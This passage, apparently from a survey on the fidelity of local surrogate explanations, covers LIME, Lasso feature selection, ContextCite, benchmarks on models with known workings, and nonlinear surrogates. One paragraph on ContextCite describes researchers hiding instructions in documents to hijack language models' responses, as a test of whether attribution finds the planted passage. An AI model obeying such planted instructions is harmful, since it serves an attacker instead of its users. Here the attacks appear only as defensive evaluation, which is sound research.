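4. It checks whether each sample's nearest neighbor has the same label, as a quick test of whether the groups are separate.
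5. If both tests succeed, it fits a linear surrogate and widens the region for as long as accuracy holds up. If not, it returns a rule or a small decision tree, with an example from each cluster of differently labeled points.

The cluster test can catch a change in the sign of a feature's weight that any single linear explanation would hide. For one half-moons input, points of the other class formed three clusters, one to its left, one to its right and one above it. A linear surrogate fitted near the left cluster gave the horizontal feature a weight of 0.79, and one fitted near the right cluster gave it −0.53.

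In tests on 12 tabular datasets with five types of classifier, linear surrogates were on average 0.124 more accurate for inputs that passed APE's check than for inputs that failed it. The share of inputs that failed depended mostly on the dataset. It was at most 16 percent for models predicting survival on the Titanic and 100 percent for models trained on a mortality dataset. The share also varied with the type of classifier. On census income data, 25 percent of inputs failed for one classifier and 65 percent for another.

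Despite these averages, the check is often wrong when used to predict a surrogate's accuracy. For a random forest trained on breast cancer data, every input passed the check, but the surrogates' labels matched the forest's only 51 percent of the time. For a neural network trained on the mortality data, every input failed, yet linear surrogates matched its labels perfectly. On three text datasets, the average difference in accuracy between inputs that passed and inputs that failed was less than 0.01. Passing the check therefore can't replace measuring fidelity on new perturbations.

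Some of the rejections are defensible, because a linear surrogate can match nearly all the labels in a region and still omit one of several ways to change the decision. But the check can also miss such cases, because it depends on its own neighborhood. For x = 0 in the two-boundary example, suppose the search finds the boundary at 1. A region centered there and just large enough to reach the input runs from 0 to 2. It contains one cluster of each label, cleanly separated, so the input would pass the check and the linear explanation would omit the boundary at −1.

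## What is lost by keeping only a few features

Curvature, interactions and extra decision boundaries limit the fidelity of a linear surrogate even when it uses every feature. Most explanations keep only K features, because few people would read a hundred weights, and this lowers fidelity further. Raising K recovers the fidelity lost to this cut, but the linear surrogate still can't capture the non-linearity of f.

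### How R² falls with K

Suppose the features vary independently across the perturbations with the same variance s², as they do with uniformly random masks. Let the full linear fit have weights w₁, w₂ and so on.

1. Each feature contributes s²wⱼ² to the variance of the surrogate's output, and the contributions add up because the features are uncorrelated.
2. The R² of the full fit is the sum of these contributions divided by the variance of f.
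3. Dropping a feature and refitting leaves the other weights unchanged, since the remaining features carry no information about the missing one. The surrogate loses only that feature's s²wⱼ².
4. The best K features are therefore those with the K largest weights, ignoring sign, and

R²(K) = R²(all) × (sum of the K largest wⱼ²) / (sum of all wⱼ²)

For example, suppose the weights are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the full linear fit has an R² of 0.8. The squared weights add up to 20.

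| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of squared weight kept | 45% | 65% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| R² | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With K = 3 features, the surrogate fails to explain 0.32 of the variance, of which 0.20 comes from non-linearity and 0.12 from dropping the other features. At K = 1, dropping features alone accounts for 0.44. A short list does well here because a few weights dominate. If f depended equally on 100 features, a list of ten would keep only 10 percent of the squared weight.

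LIME selects the K features with Lasso and then refits their weights. When features are independent, Lasso moves every weight toward zero by the same amount and drops the features whose weights reach zero. In the example, a penalty just strong enough to drop the three features with the smallest weights also shrinks the remaining weights from 3, 2 and 2 to 2, 1 and 1, which gives an R² of 0.56. Refitting restores the original weights and raises R² to 0.68.

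### When a kept feature stands in for a dropped one

This simple rule fails when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's model adds income and savings and ignores home value. All three have variance 1. Income and savings are uncorrelated, but home value has a correlation of 0.7 with each.

| Features kept | Weights after refitting | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Home value | 1.40 | 0.98 |
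| Home value, income | 1.37, 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Income, savings | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Home value, income, savings | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lasso picks home value first because its correlation with the model's output is 0.99, compared with 0.71 for income or savings. At K = 2, Lasso adds income or savings, but refitting still gives nearly all the weight to home value, which the model never uses. The resulting explanation has an R² of 0.98. Refitting cannot correct the error because it adjusts only the weights of features already selected. The same mechanism underlies Rudin's warning about surrogates that wrongly include race.

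LIME's independent sampling for tables avoids the problem, but its masks for text do not. If every number of kept words is equally likely, a mask keeps both of two given words a third of the time, instead of a quarter as with independent sampling, so the words have a correlation of 1/3. Before the kernel reweights the masks, each word omitted from a list of K words then adds 1/(K + 2) of its weight to every listed word. If the six weights above belonged to words, a list of three would show 3.6, 2.6 and 2.6 instead of 3, 2 and 2. These weights would exaggerate the effect of deleting each word, even though the list would account for 93 percent of the variance that the full linear fit explains, up from 85 percent with independent masks.

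### Choosing K

Ribeiro and colleagues kept a constant number of features, K, which they set to 10 in their image examples. They noted that K could depend on how much a user can handle or vary between inputs, but left this to later work. Fixed values remain common. Amparore and colleagues kept four features in their caffeine example, and Chen and colleagues asked for five factors. With a fixed K, some inputs get a nearly complete explanation and others get only a small fraction of one.

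Plotting fidelity against K shows which is the case. Each point comes from selecting K features and refitting the surrogate on them with one set of perturbations, then computing its R² on a fresh set. Every K uses the same two sets, so the curve needs no more queries than a single held-out score.

In the six-weight example, the curve climbs by 0.16 at each step up to K = 3 and by 0.04 after that, so three features are a sensible choice. The curve ends at 0.80, and no choice of K can bring it to 1. When a curve ends low, a different surrogate or neighborhood is needed. If it climbs slowly all the way, merging features into groups may help. On fresh perturbations, the curve can fall once extra features mostly fit noise. A flat curve does not guarantee that the right features were kept. The lender's curve, for example, is already flat at 0.98 with home value alone.

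A single R² does not show why a surrogate fits poorly. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a gradient boosting machine on simulated data in which four features determined the label, apart from some random label flips, and eight were noise. Hall then used Lasso surrogates to explain a low, a middling and a high prediction, with R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40 respectively. For the high prediction, a noise feature made the largest contribution. Hall describes these explanations as highly interpretable but low in fidelity, and says a poor fit often indicates extreme non-linearity or strong interactions. That is plausible here because the simulated rule multiplies features together. But a surrogate would also fit poorly if Lasso had removed too many features, and distinguishing between these causes requires the R² of the full linear fit.

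### What people can use

The case for a small K depends on how much readers can absorb. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

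In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best by a wide margin. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw none and knew only that it used eight features. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

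Visible weights also made one kind of error harder to catch. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted about $1.5 million, far too much. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who did not. The number of features had no strong effect on such corrections. The gap between the two groups disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and in the fourth when people were warned about the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

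These experiments support short feature lists for readers who need to anticipate a model's output. They compared only two features with eight, so they do not show whether five are better than seven. They also did not test what is lost by shortening a surrogate explanation, because participants saw the model's actual weights and the two-feature model predicted almost as well as the eight-feature one. A two-feature LIME explanation may be just as easy to use and still mislead its reader.

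Correlation between features may have affected the longer list too. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to offset its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers note that participants may have taken this for a mistake.

### Whether the loss is avoidable

For a fixed list of features, using fewer of them can never improve the best possible fit, because any surrogate with K features is also a surrogate with K + 1 features in which the extra one has a weight of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat fidelity and simplicity as competing goals, and write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

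How much fidelity is lost depends on the features, however. Suppose a model responds to the average brightness of an image divided into 100 equal patches. A list of ten patches keeps 10 percent of the squared weight, while a single "brightness" feature keeps all of it. Knab and colleagues likewise list inadequate features and overly simple surrogates among the causes of low fidelity. But someone has to find better features, and they may be less informative. For example, a weight on a whole paragraph does not show which sentence mattered. Still, when a model relies on a few recognizable parts of its input, a short list can lose almost no fidelity.

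### A favorable case: ContextCite

Language models that answer questions from documents often come close to this. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fitted sparse linear surrogates to find out which sentences of a document led a model to make a given statement. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences, and draw random masks that keep each sentence with probability ½.
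2. For each mask, compute how likely the model would be to produce the same statement from the remaining sentences, and convert this probability into log odds.
3. Fit the log odds with Lasso, and report the weights as the sentences' scores.

The masks meet the conditions of the K-feature formula, and using log odds avoids the interactions that a probability scale creates. The scores are somewhat too small because there is no refitting step.

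In one example, the document had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 masks. Ordinary least squares would have 99 unknowns and 32 equations, so infinitely many surrogates would fit perfectly. Lasso can still find a good one if only a few sentences matter. By a standard result, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k·log(d), where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total. If k stayed the same, doubling the document to 196 sentences would require only about 15 percent more masks. Sparsity improves fidelity here, since Lasso surrogates had a lower RMSE on held-out masks than least-squares ones when few masks were available for fitting.

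Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted how many source sentences affect each statement a model generates when it summarizes news articles, which averaged 32 sentences, or answers questions from Wikipedia articles, which averaged 103. They called a sentence relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the statement's probability, and usually found only a handful. This test somewhat overstates sparsity. If a fact appears twice, both sentences look irrelevant because removing one leaves the other.

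The main measure of fidelity in ContextCite is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities on random masks. With 32 masks, ContextCite scored higher than methods based on attention, gradients or text similarity, and more masks raised its score further. Like faithfulness correlation, the score does not test how far the output would move.

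In another test, the researchers hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, so they knew which passage ContextCite should identify. For Llama 3 8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 computer-generated ones. These are easy cases because one passage largely determines the response.

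The choice of features also matters. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, the rank correlation dropped. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words interact more than sentences do. In the first case, fidelity would rise slowly with K, and in the second, it would still be low at the largest K.

#### Repeated and already known facts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are removed. If any one of three sentences is enough and the output is either 1 or 0, each sentence gets a weight of ¼ and R² is 0.43, as for a three-way AND. A short list of features could omit all three, although together they decide the answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added near-duplicate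 passages to prompts to measure how methods divide credit among copies, and reports structural failures in methods that score each passage by its marginal effect.

Leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing a single sentence, would be zero for all three sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024), which offers faster ways to estimate these scores, describes ContextCite as an approximation of them. ContextCite's scores can differ considerably from leave-one-out scores when sentences repeat each other.

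A sentence can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, call such scores unfaithful because the sentence does support the answer. But the low score correctly describes the model's behavior if removing the sentence doesn't change the model's output.

The same study measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains when a model is given only the top-ranked segments. For Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's top segment alone recovered 38 percent of the gain, the top two also recovered 38 percent, and the top three recovered 63 percent. The measurements look noisy, since with a rival method, TracLLM, removing the top segment eliminated 75 percent of the gain but removing the top two eliminated only 38 percent.

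#### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

*Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to long conversations between users and AI agents, using 64 model runs per explanation. When applied once to a whole conversation, ContextCite was worse at identifying early sources than at recovering the structure of the chain. *Tokengeist* gives the surrogate's sparsity as the likely cause. Another possible cause is that a statement can depend on a source indirectly, through an earlier statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had pointed out that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source document may hardly affect it. Raising K would not help in that case, but tracing each step back in turn would, and *Tokengeist* recovered more of the chain's structure that way.

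*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the number of model runs needed for each explanation. It predicts the surrogate's weights from the model's attention, which measures how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. Training takes about 64,000 model runs, but each new explanation takes less computation than half a run. These explanations were about as good as those from surrogates fitted separately to each example with many masks.

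Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models. They prove that the number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out score can depend only on the permitted error, not on the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the higher-order terms of the model's Taylor expansion shrink quickly, and measurements on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this. The k·log(d) result behind ContextCite also requires the response to be close to linear and to depend on few sentences. Both of the faster methods need access to the model's internals, whereas ContextCite needs only the probability of the response.

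## Tests on models whose workings are known

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents, which gave them a correct answer to check ContextCite's explanations against. Researchers can test other methods in a similar way by using a model simple enough to read. They build or train the model, work out from its formula how much each feature contributes to an output, run the explanation method as if the model were a black box, and compare the two sets of numbers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same principle to fidelity metrics, which they tested on readable decision trees.

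Such a test can show different things depending on how the explanation's numbers are compared with the true ones. For example, a loan model's true contributions might be +4 for income, −2 for defaults, +1 for age and 0 for postcode, while an explanation gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

| Comparison | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | All three, with no false ones | Signs and sizes |
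| Signs | Two of three correct | Sizes |
| Rank by absolute size | Perfect | Signs and exact sizes |
| Cosine similarity (1 is perfect) | 0.62 | Overall scale |
| Euclidean distance (0 is perfect) | 4.3 | Nothing |

The explanation looks perfect by two of these comparisons, although it has the wrong sign for defaults and all its weights are ten times too small. By Euclidean distance, it is barely better than one that gives every feature zero weight, which would score 4.6.

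### Finding the right features

The original test of LIME used the first comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, using at most ten words per prediction. For 400 test reviews of each product, LIME produced a list of up to ten words to explain the model's prediction, using 15,000 perturbations per review. On average, the lists contained over 90 percent of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both products. Another method, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

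The lists had room for every relevant word, which made high recall easier to reach. If a tree uses four words in a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones still has a recall of 100 percent. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights are accurate. In the earlier example of "free" and "prize", the weights are the same whether the spam filter needs both words or just one. Recall is perfect in both cases, even though the weights misstate the effect of deleting a word.

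Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing the weights in another experiment. They marked a quarter of the features at random as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed the black box's label. They then used LIME's surrogate to predict whether the label would change, by subtracting the weights of those features. LIME had higher F1 scores than three simpler methods for all four types of black box. But a badly wrong weight can pass this test if it leaves the surrogate on the correct side of the threshold.

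Finding the right feature is enough for some purposes. In a further experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. At first, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group, so a second look at the photographs may explain some of the change.

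### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose a minimum standard for the weights, which they call model recovery. If the black box belongs to the same family as the surrogate, some setting of the method's perturbations should make the surrogate identical to the black box. When both are linear, the method should return the black box's own weights.

When features are continuous, methods that add continuous noise to the input meet this standard, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise. LIME with masks, Kernel SHAP and occlusion do not meet it, because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, replacing it with zero lowers the output by 6, so these methods return 6.

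Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For 100 test inputs, plain gradients and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and two gradient methods that multiply by the input returned each weight times the value of its feature. A logistic regression on home-equity loans gave similar results.

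A surrogate can fail this test and still have high local fidelity. In the example, a surrogate that gives 6 matches f exactly on every mask, and dividing the 6 by the feature's value recovers the weight of 2. Han and colleagues suggest an equivalent change to the loss.

Their second example has no such remedy. The function f is sin(wx), and the surrogate comes from the same family of sine functions. At an input where wx equals π, the mask either keeps x, which gives sin(π) = 0, or replaces it with zero, which gives sin(0) = 0. Every output the method samples is therefore zero, although f rises to 1 between those two points. For this reason, Han and colleagues recommend continuous noise for continuous features and masks for features that are naturally present or absent.

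Even a linear model has more than one set of "true" feature effects. Suppose a credit score is twice the number of years in a job plus the number of bank accounts. An applicant has three years and five accounts, and the averages are three and one.

| Meaning of a feature's effect | Years in job | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution measured from zero | 6 | 5 |
| Contribution measured from the average | 0 | 4 |

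Plain gradients give the first row, replacing features with zero gives the second, and SHAP with typical applicants as its background gives the third. All three are correct, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other two as errors.

### Readable models trained on real data

This problem affects one of the largest tests of this kind. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers on 20 others. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log odds, like those of logistic regression, are a sum of one term per feature. The study used those terms as the true contributions and had the explanation methods explain the log odds.

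The study tested LIME and Kernel SHAP with 5,000 perturbations each. It also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in output. The main score was the rank correlation between the absolute values of the true and reported contributions, so it did not measure whether the signs were correct. The table gives the averages and separates classification datasets that include categorical features, such as occupation, from those that don't.

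| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | All 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 6 with only numerical features | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 with only numerical features | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

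Without the split, LIME averages 0.26 for logistic regression and 0.14 for naive Bayes. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP explain linear regression accurately but cannot currently be trusted for classification in high-stakes decisions. They suggest this may be because the methods fit linear surrogates to probabilities, or because these classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither explanation fits the experiment well, because the methods received log odds rather than probabilities, and the log odds of a logistic regression are as linear as the output of a linear regression.

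The split points to categorical features instead, which Rahnama and colleagues also list among the factors that lower accuracy. Part of the reason is probably a mismatch in how contributions are defined. The study rescaled numerical features to an average of zero, so their contributions are the same whether measured from zero or from the average. But it turned each categorical feature into yes-or-no features, one per category. A person has only one occupation, so every other occupation has a value of 0 and a "true" contribution of 0. LIME and SHAP can still give those features nonzero weights, since not being a manager may matter compared with the average person. This may not be the whole cause, because accuracy fell only slightly for LIME and SHAP when the researchers converted numerical features into categorical ones in synthetic data for logistic regression.

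Other results also raise doubts about the comparison. For linear regression, the average cosine similarity was only 0.05 for LIME and 0.075 for SHAP, despite the high rank correlations. When features average zero, Kernel SHAP should return almost exactly weight times value for a linear model, which would give a cosine near 1. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), used the same 20 classification datasets but reported an average rank correlation of 0.50 for LIME on logistic regression, nearly double the later figure. On the Titanic data, the score fell from 0.78 to −0.02 between the two versions. These differences make the study weak evidence that linear surrogates cannot explain logistic regression. It is better evidence that averages hide large differences between inputs. On census income data, LIME's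 rank correlations for individual people ranged from −1 to 1.

### Models with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, convert each method's output to a common definition before scoring it. They also allow the model to contain interactions. Each model is a sum of effects, and an effect may involve one feature or several. One of their examples is

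F(x) = x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

An explanation with one number per feature has no single number for a term that involves two features, such as log(x₁x₄). The MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups effects that share features and compares the totals for each group. If a model contains a joint effect of x₁ and x₂, the algorithm compares that effect's true contribution with the sum of the explanation's contributions for x₁ and x₂.

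This rule is lenient. If the joint effect contributes 5, an explanation that assigns 100 to one feature and −95 to the other gets a perfect score. Even so, on 2,000 synthetic models, every method's errors grew as interactions became more numerous and involved more features. Errors also grew with the total number of features. LIME seemed to improve with more features, but only because it failed to return explanations for many of the harder models.

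The researchers also used real data to train generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and additive neural networks, which add up the outputs of smaller networks. The table shows the average cosine distance from the true contributions, where 0 is perfect.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
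| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity loans | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's advantage comes partly from the conversion. For LIME, Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each weight by the feature's value. If an effect is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9, but the exact slope is 6 and the converted value is 6 × 3 = 18, so even a perfect local slope gets a poor score. SHAP reports each contribution relative to the effect's average, and the conversion adds the true average back. That makes SHAP almost exact for effects of a single feature, but a user explaining a real black box would not know those averages. The growth in errors with interactions is therefore more informative than the gap between LIME and SHAP.

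The study also tested whether methods whose contributions add up to the right output divide that output correctly among the features. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models in the table. Each correlation is based on only a handful of methods, but the low ones illustrate that a good match to f's outputs does not guarantee correct contributions.

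### Taking the truth from the data

Some benchmarks train an ordinary black box on synthetic data and treat the rule that generated the data as the correct explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, divided a space of eight features into six regions with a decision tree. In each region, a different linear rule with three features decided the label. (The paper gives the features a range of 0 to 1 and the three coefficients a value of 1. Every label would then be the same, so the experiment must have used different values.)

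The researchers trained a random forest on the data, picked one point in each region, and ran LIME 100 times on each point with three features per explanation. LIME mostly selected the features that divide the space into regions. In three regions, these crowded out the features in the local rule. For the point in one of those regions, they reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth, and LIME then found the correct local features.

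This agrees with Laugel and colleagues' finding that wide sampling hides local effects. But the features that divide the space still matter, because changing them can move the input into a region with a different rule, so LIME may have been right to select them for a wide neighborhood. The forest may also have learned the local rules only approximately, and the test cannot separate the forest's mistakes from LIME's.

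Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, apply the same idea to images. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two simple shapes, a T or an L made of four blocks, on a noisy background. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. There are four tasks, each with 40,000 images per background:

- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
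- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the exclusive-or task, both shapes are always present, and the label depends on whether they are both bright, both dark, or one of each.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on classifiers with at least 80 percent accuracy. The image backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. On the exclusive-or task, the neural networks were at least 99.9 percent accurate, so any errors in the explanations were not due to inaccurate models.

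No method was best overall, and LIME's maps often made no visual sense. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter outscored nearly every method on the third and fourth tasks. LIME ran with its library's default settings. If every pixel counts as a feature, LIME has to estimate 4,096 weights, so some of its failures may be due to too few perturbations.

The filter is an edge detector that never queries the classifier, so it cannot describe how the classifier works. Its success suggests that maps can score well on the benchmark by locating the shape, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Clark and colleagues note that the shapes in the third task stood out unusually clearly.

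### What counts as a false positive

XAI-TRIS uses smoothed backgrounds to create suppressor variables. On its own, a suppressor has no relationship with the label, but it helps a model remove noise. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. An explanation that gives x₂ a weight of −1 describes f correctly, and changing x₂ changes the output. Under the XAI-TRIS definition, however, x₂ is a false positive because it carries no information about the label by itself.

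Clark and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that people often expect an explanation to identify features related to the outcome. A highlighted patch of background would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease in a scan, but an auditor who wants to know what the model responds to needs to see that patch. So a low score on XAI-TRIS is a reason not to use a method to learn about the world, but it is not direct evidence of low local fidelity.

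A trained model can also leave parts of the rule that generated its data unused. In the linear task, a classifier could check only for the T and not the L. Clark and colleagues accept that such a model would be equally correct. One of their scores allows for this by measuring the share of all importance that falls on the shapes' pixels, with no penalty for omitting some of them. It still penalizes importance given to suppressors that the model uses.

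*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) keeps the same standard, using XAI-TRIS and brain scans with artificial lesions, which have more natural shapes and backgrounds. It tunes each method's settings on separate images before scoring, so default settings are less of a concern.

### Networks written by hand

To make sure that a model follows the intended rule, researchers can set its weights themselves instead of training it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, do this for small neural networks, each paired with synthetic data on which it is perfectly accurate. They call the pairs unit tests, after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of software. Each one isolates a single behavior:

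- One feature cancels another. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken medicine to reduce fever.
- A value of zero matters. A heart rate of 0 is vital information, but a method that removes features by setting them to zero would leave it unchanged and give it no weight.
- The weight of one feature depends on another. Salary might count more toward a credit score for older clients than for younger ones.
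- The slope jumps at a threshold, so a tiny change to the input can alter a slope-based explanation completely.

Other tests cover plain weighted sums, irrelevant features and logical formulas. XAI-Units also includes image and text tests, as well as trained versions of the networks for comparison.

Even when a network is written by hand and what f computes is known exactly, an interaction can be divided among features in more than one way. Suppose the network multiplies salary by a weight of 1 for younger clients and 2 for older ones. For an older client with a salary of 3, salary and age together contribute 6. One could assign all 6 to salary, because the network multiplies salary by the weight. Shapley values computed against a baseline of a younger client with no salary would instead assign 4.5 to salary and 1.5 to age. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning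 Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, found similar differences among four methods that summarize whole models additively, each of which treats the non-additive parts differently.

Lee and colleagues supply correct scores for AND and OR, but not for logical formulas in general. For other formulas, they use infidelity as the default score, which doesn't require an agreed way to divide credit.

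### Whether the results carry over to deployed models

Handwritten networks avoid the risk that a trained model does not follow the intended rule, but they resemble deployed models even less than trained test models do. Lee and colleagues chose artificial cases because real data would mix several behaviors. Rahnama and colleagues present their test only as a sanity check. They argue that a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex one, but a method that passes still needs further testing. Carmichael and Scheirer add that ordinary neural networks contain more and larger interactions than the models they tested.

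This argument is convincing when the cause of a failure is also present in deployed models, as interactions usually are. It is much weaker when the failure comes from the benchmark's definition of a contribution, as it probably does in part for categorical features. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can be too strict and lead people to reject a method that suits their purpose.

Simple models are especially useful for exposing faults in explanation software. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular library implements one of its methods, and Gosiewska and Biecek found interactions in their benchmark's additive models, where interactions should have been rare or absent. Faults like these can affect explanations of any model, including large ones. Passing the tests is less informative, because a method can recover every weight of a linear model and still be unable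 to represent the interactions in a deployed network.

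## Quadratic, spline and tree surrogates

LIME's optimization problem allows G to be any family of models, so researchers have replaced the linear surrogate with nonlinear ones and kept the rest of the procedure. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, trace low fidelity to two separate causes: perturbations too far from the input, and a surrogate too inflexible to approximate f. New methods often change both the perturbations and the surrogate, which makes it hard to tell how much the more flexible surrogate contributed.

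The function f(x) = |x| at x = 0 is a useful test case. It rises by the same amount in both directions, so for perturbations spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is the constant 0.5, with an R² of 0 and an RMSE of 0.29.

### Polynomials

A quadratic surrogate adds a squared term for each feature and, in its full form, a product for each pair of features. The best quadratic for |x| is about 0.19 + 0.94x², with an R² of 0.94.

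The gain was much smaller in an early test on real data. In *QLIME*, Bramhall, Horn and colleagues (2020) explained a staffing company's model that predicts whether placing a candidate will succeed. The quadratic surrogate's mean squared error was 3.8 percent lower than LIME's for successful placements and 2.9 percent lower for unsuccessful ones. Both reductions are below 2 percent when measured in RMSE.

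Squared terms add nothing when features are binary, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Masks and LIME's default bins both give binary features, so only the product terms can improve the fit.

The main drawback of a full quadratic surrogate is its number of coefficients. With 32 features, it has 561, compared with 33 for a linear surrogate. With 5,000 perturbations, the extra coefficients raise the average R² that chance alone would produce on the fitting samples from 0.006 to 0.11.

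Duell, Fan and Seisenberger, in *Towards Polynomial Adaptive Local Explanations for Healthcare Classifiers*, let the polynomial degree vary from patient to patient. Their black box predicts whether people with lung cancer will survive more than six months, using artificial records modeled on English cancer data. For 25 patients, RMSE fell as the degree rose. However, they measured the error on the same perturbations they had used for fitting, where a higher degree almost always fits better. They acknowledge that the polynomials may overfit.

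Users of this method see the polynomial's slope for each feature at the patient's own values, ranked by size, rather than the polynomial itself. For one patient, the quadratic's top three features included weight, while the cubic's top feature was a cancer registration code, although the slope of a code has no clear meaning. Unlike LIME, the method withholds the explanation if the surrogate's error at the input exceeds a limit that the user sets.

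### Mixtures of lines

A mixture of regressions fits several linear models at once. LEMNA, a 2018 method for explaining security software such as malware detectors, uses this approach. It starts with a guess at the models, assigns each perturbation to one of them, refits them, and repeats the last two steps until the models stop changing. A penalty pushes neighboring features toward equal weights, which suits sequences such as the bytes of a program. LEMNA then picks the model that best matches f near the input and shows the user that model's most important features. Someone has to choose the number of models, and the repeated fitting takes more computation than a single regression.

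For |x|, every perturbation lies on one of the lines x and −x, but matching a perturbation to its line requires knowing f's output there. For a new point, a mixture with fixed shares of one half predicts the average of the lines, ½x − ½x = 0. This prediction has an R² of −3, which is worse than predicting the constant 0.5. In general, a mixture with fixed shares has a linear average prediction, so its advantage is that it separates the perturbations into groups. The user sees only one line, and would learn either that the output rises with x or that it falls, depending on which line the method picks.

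### Trees

A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns one constant for each final group, or leaf. Approximating |x| with splits at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 gives three leaves and an R² of 0.75. Reaching 0.99 with evenly spaced splits takes 19 leaves.

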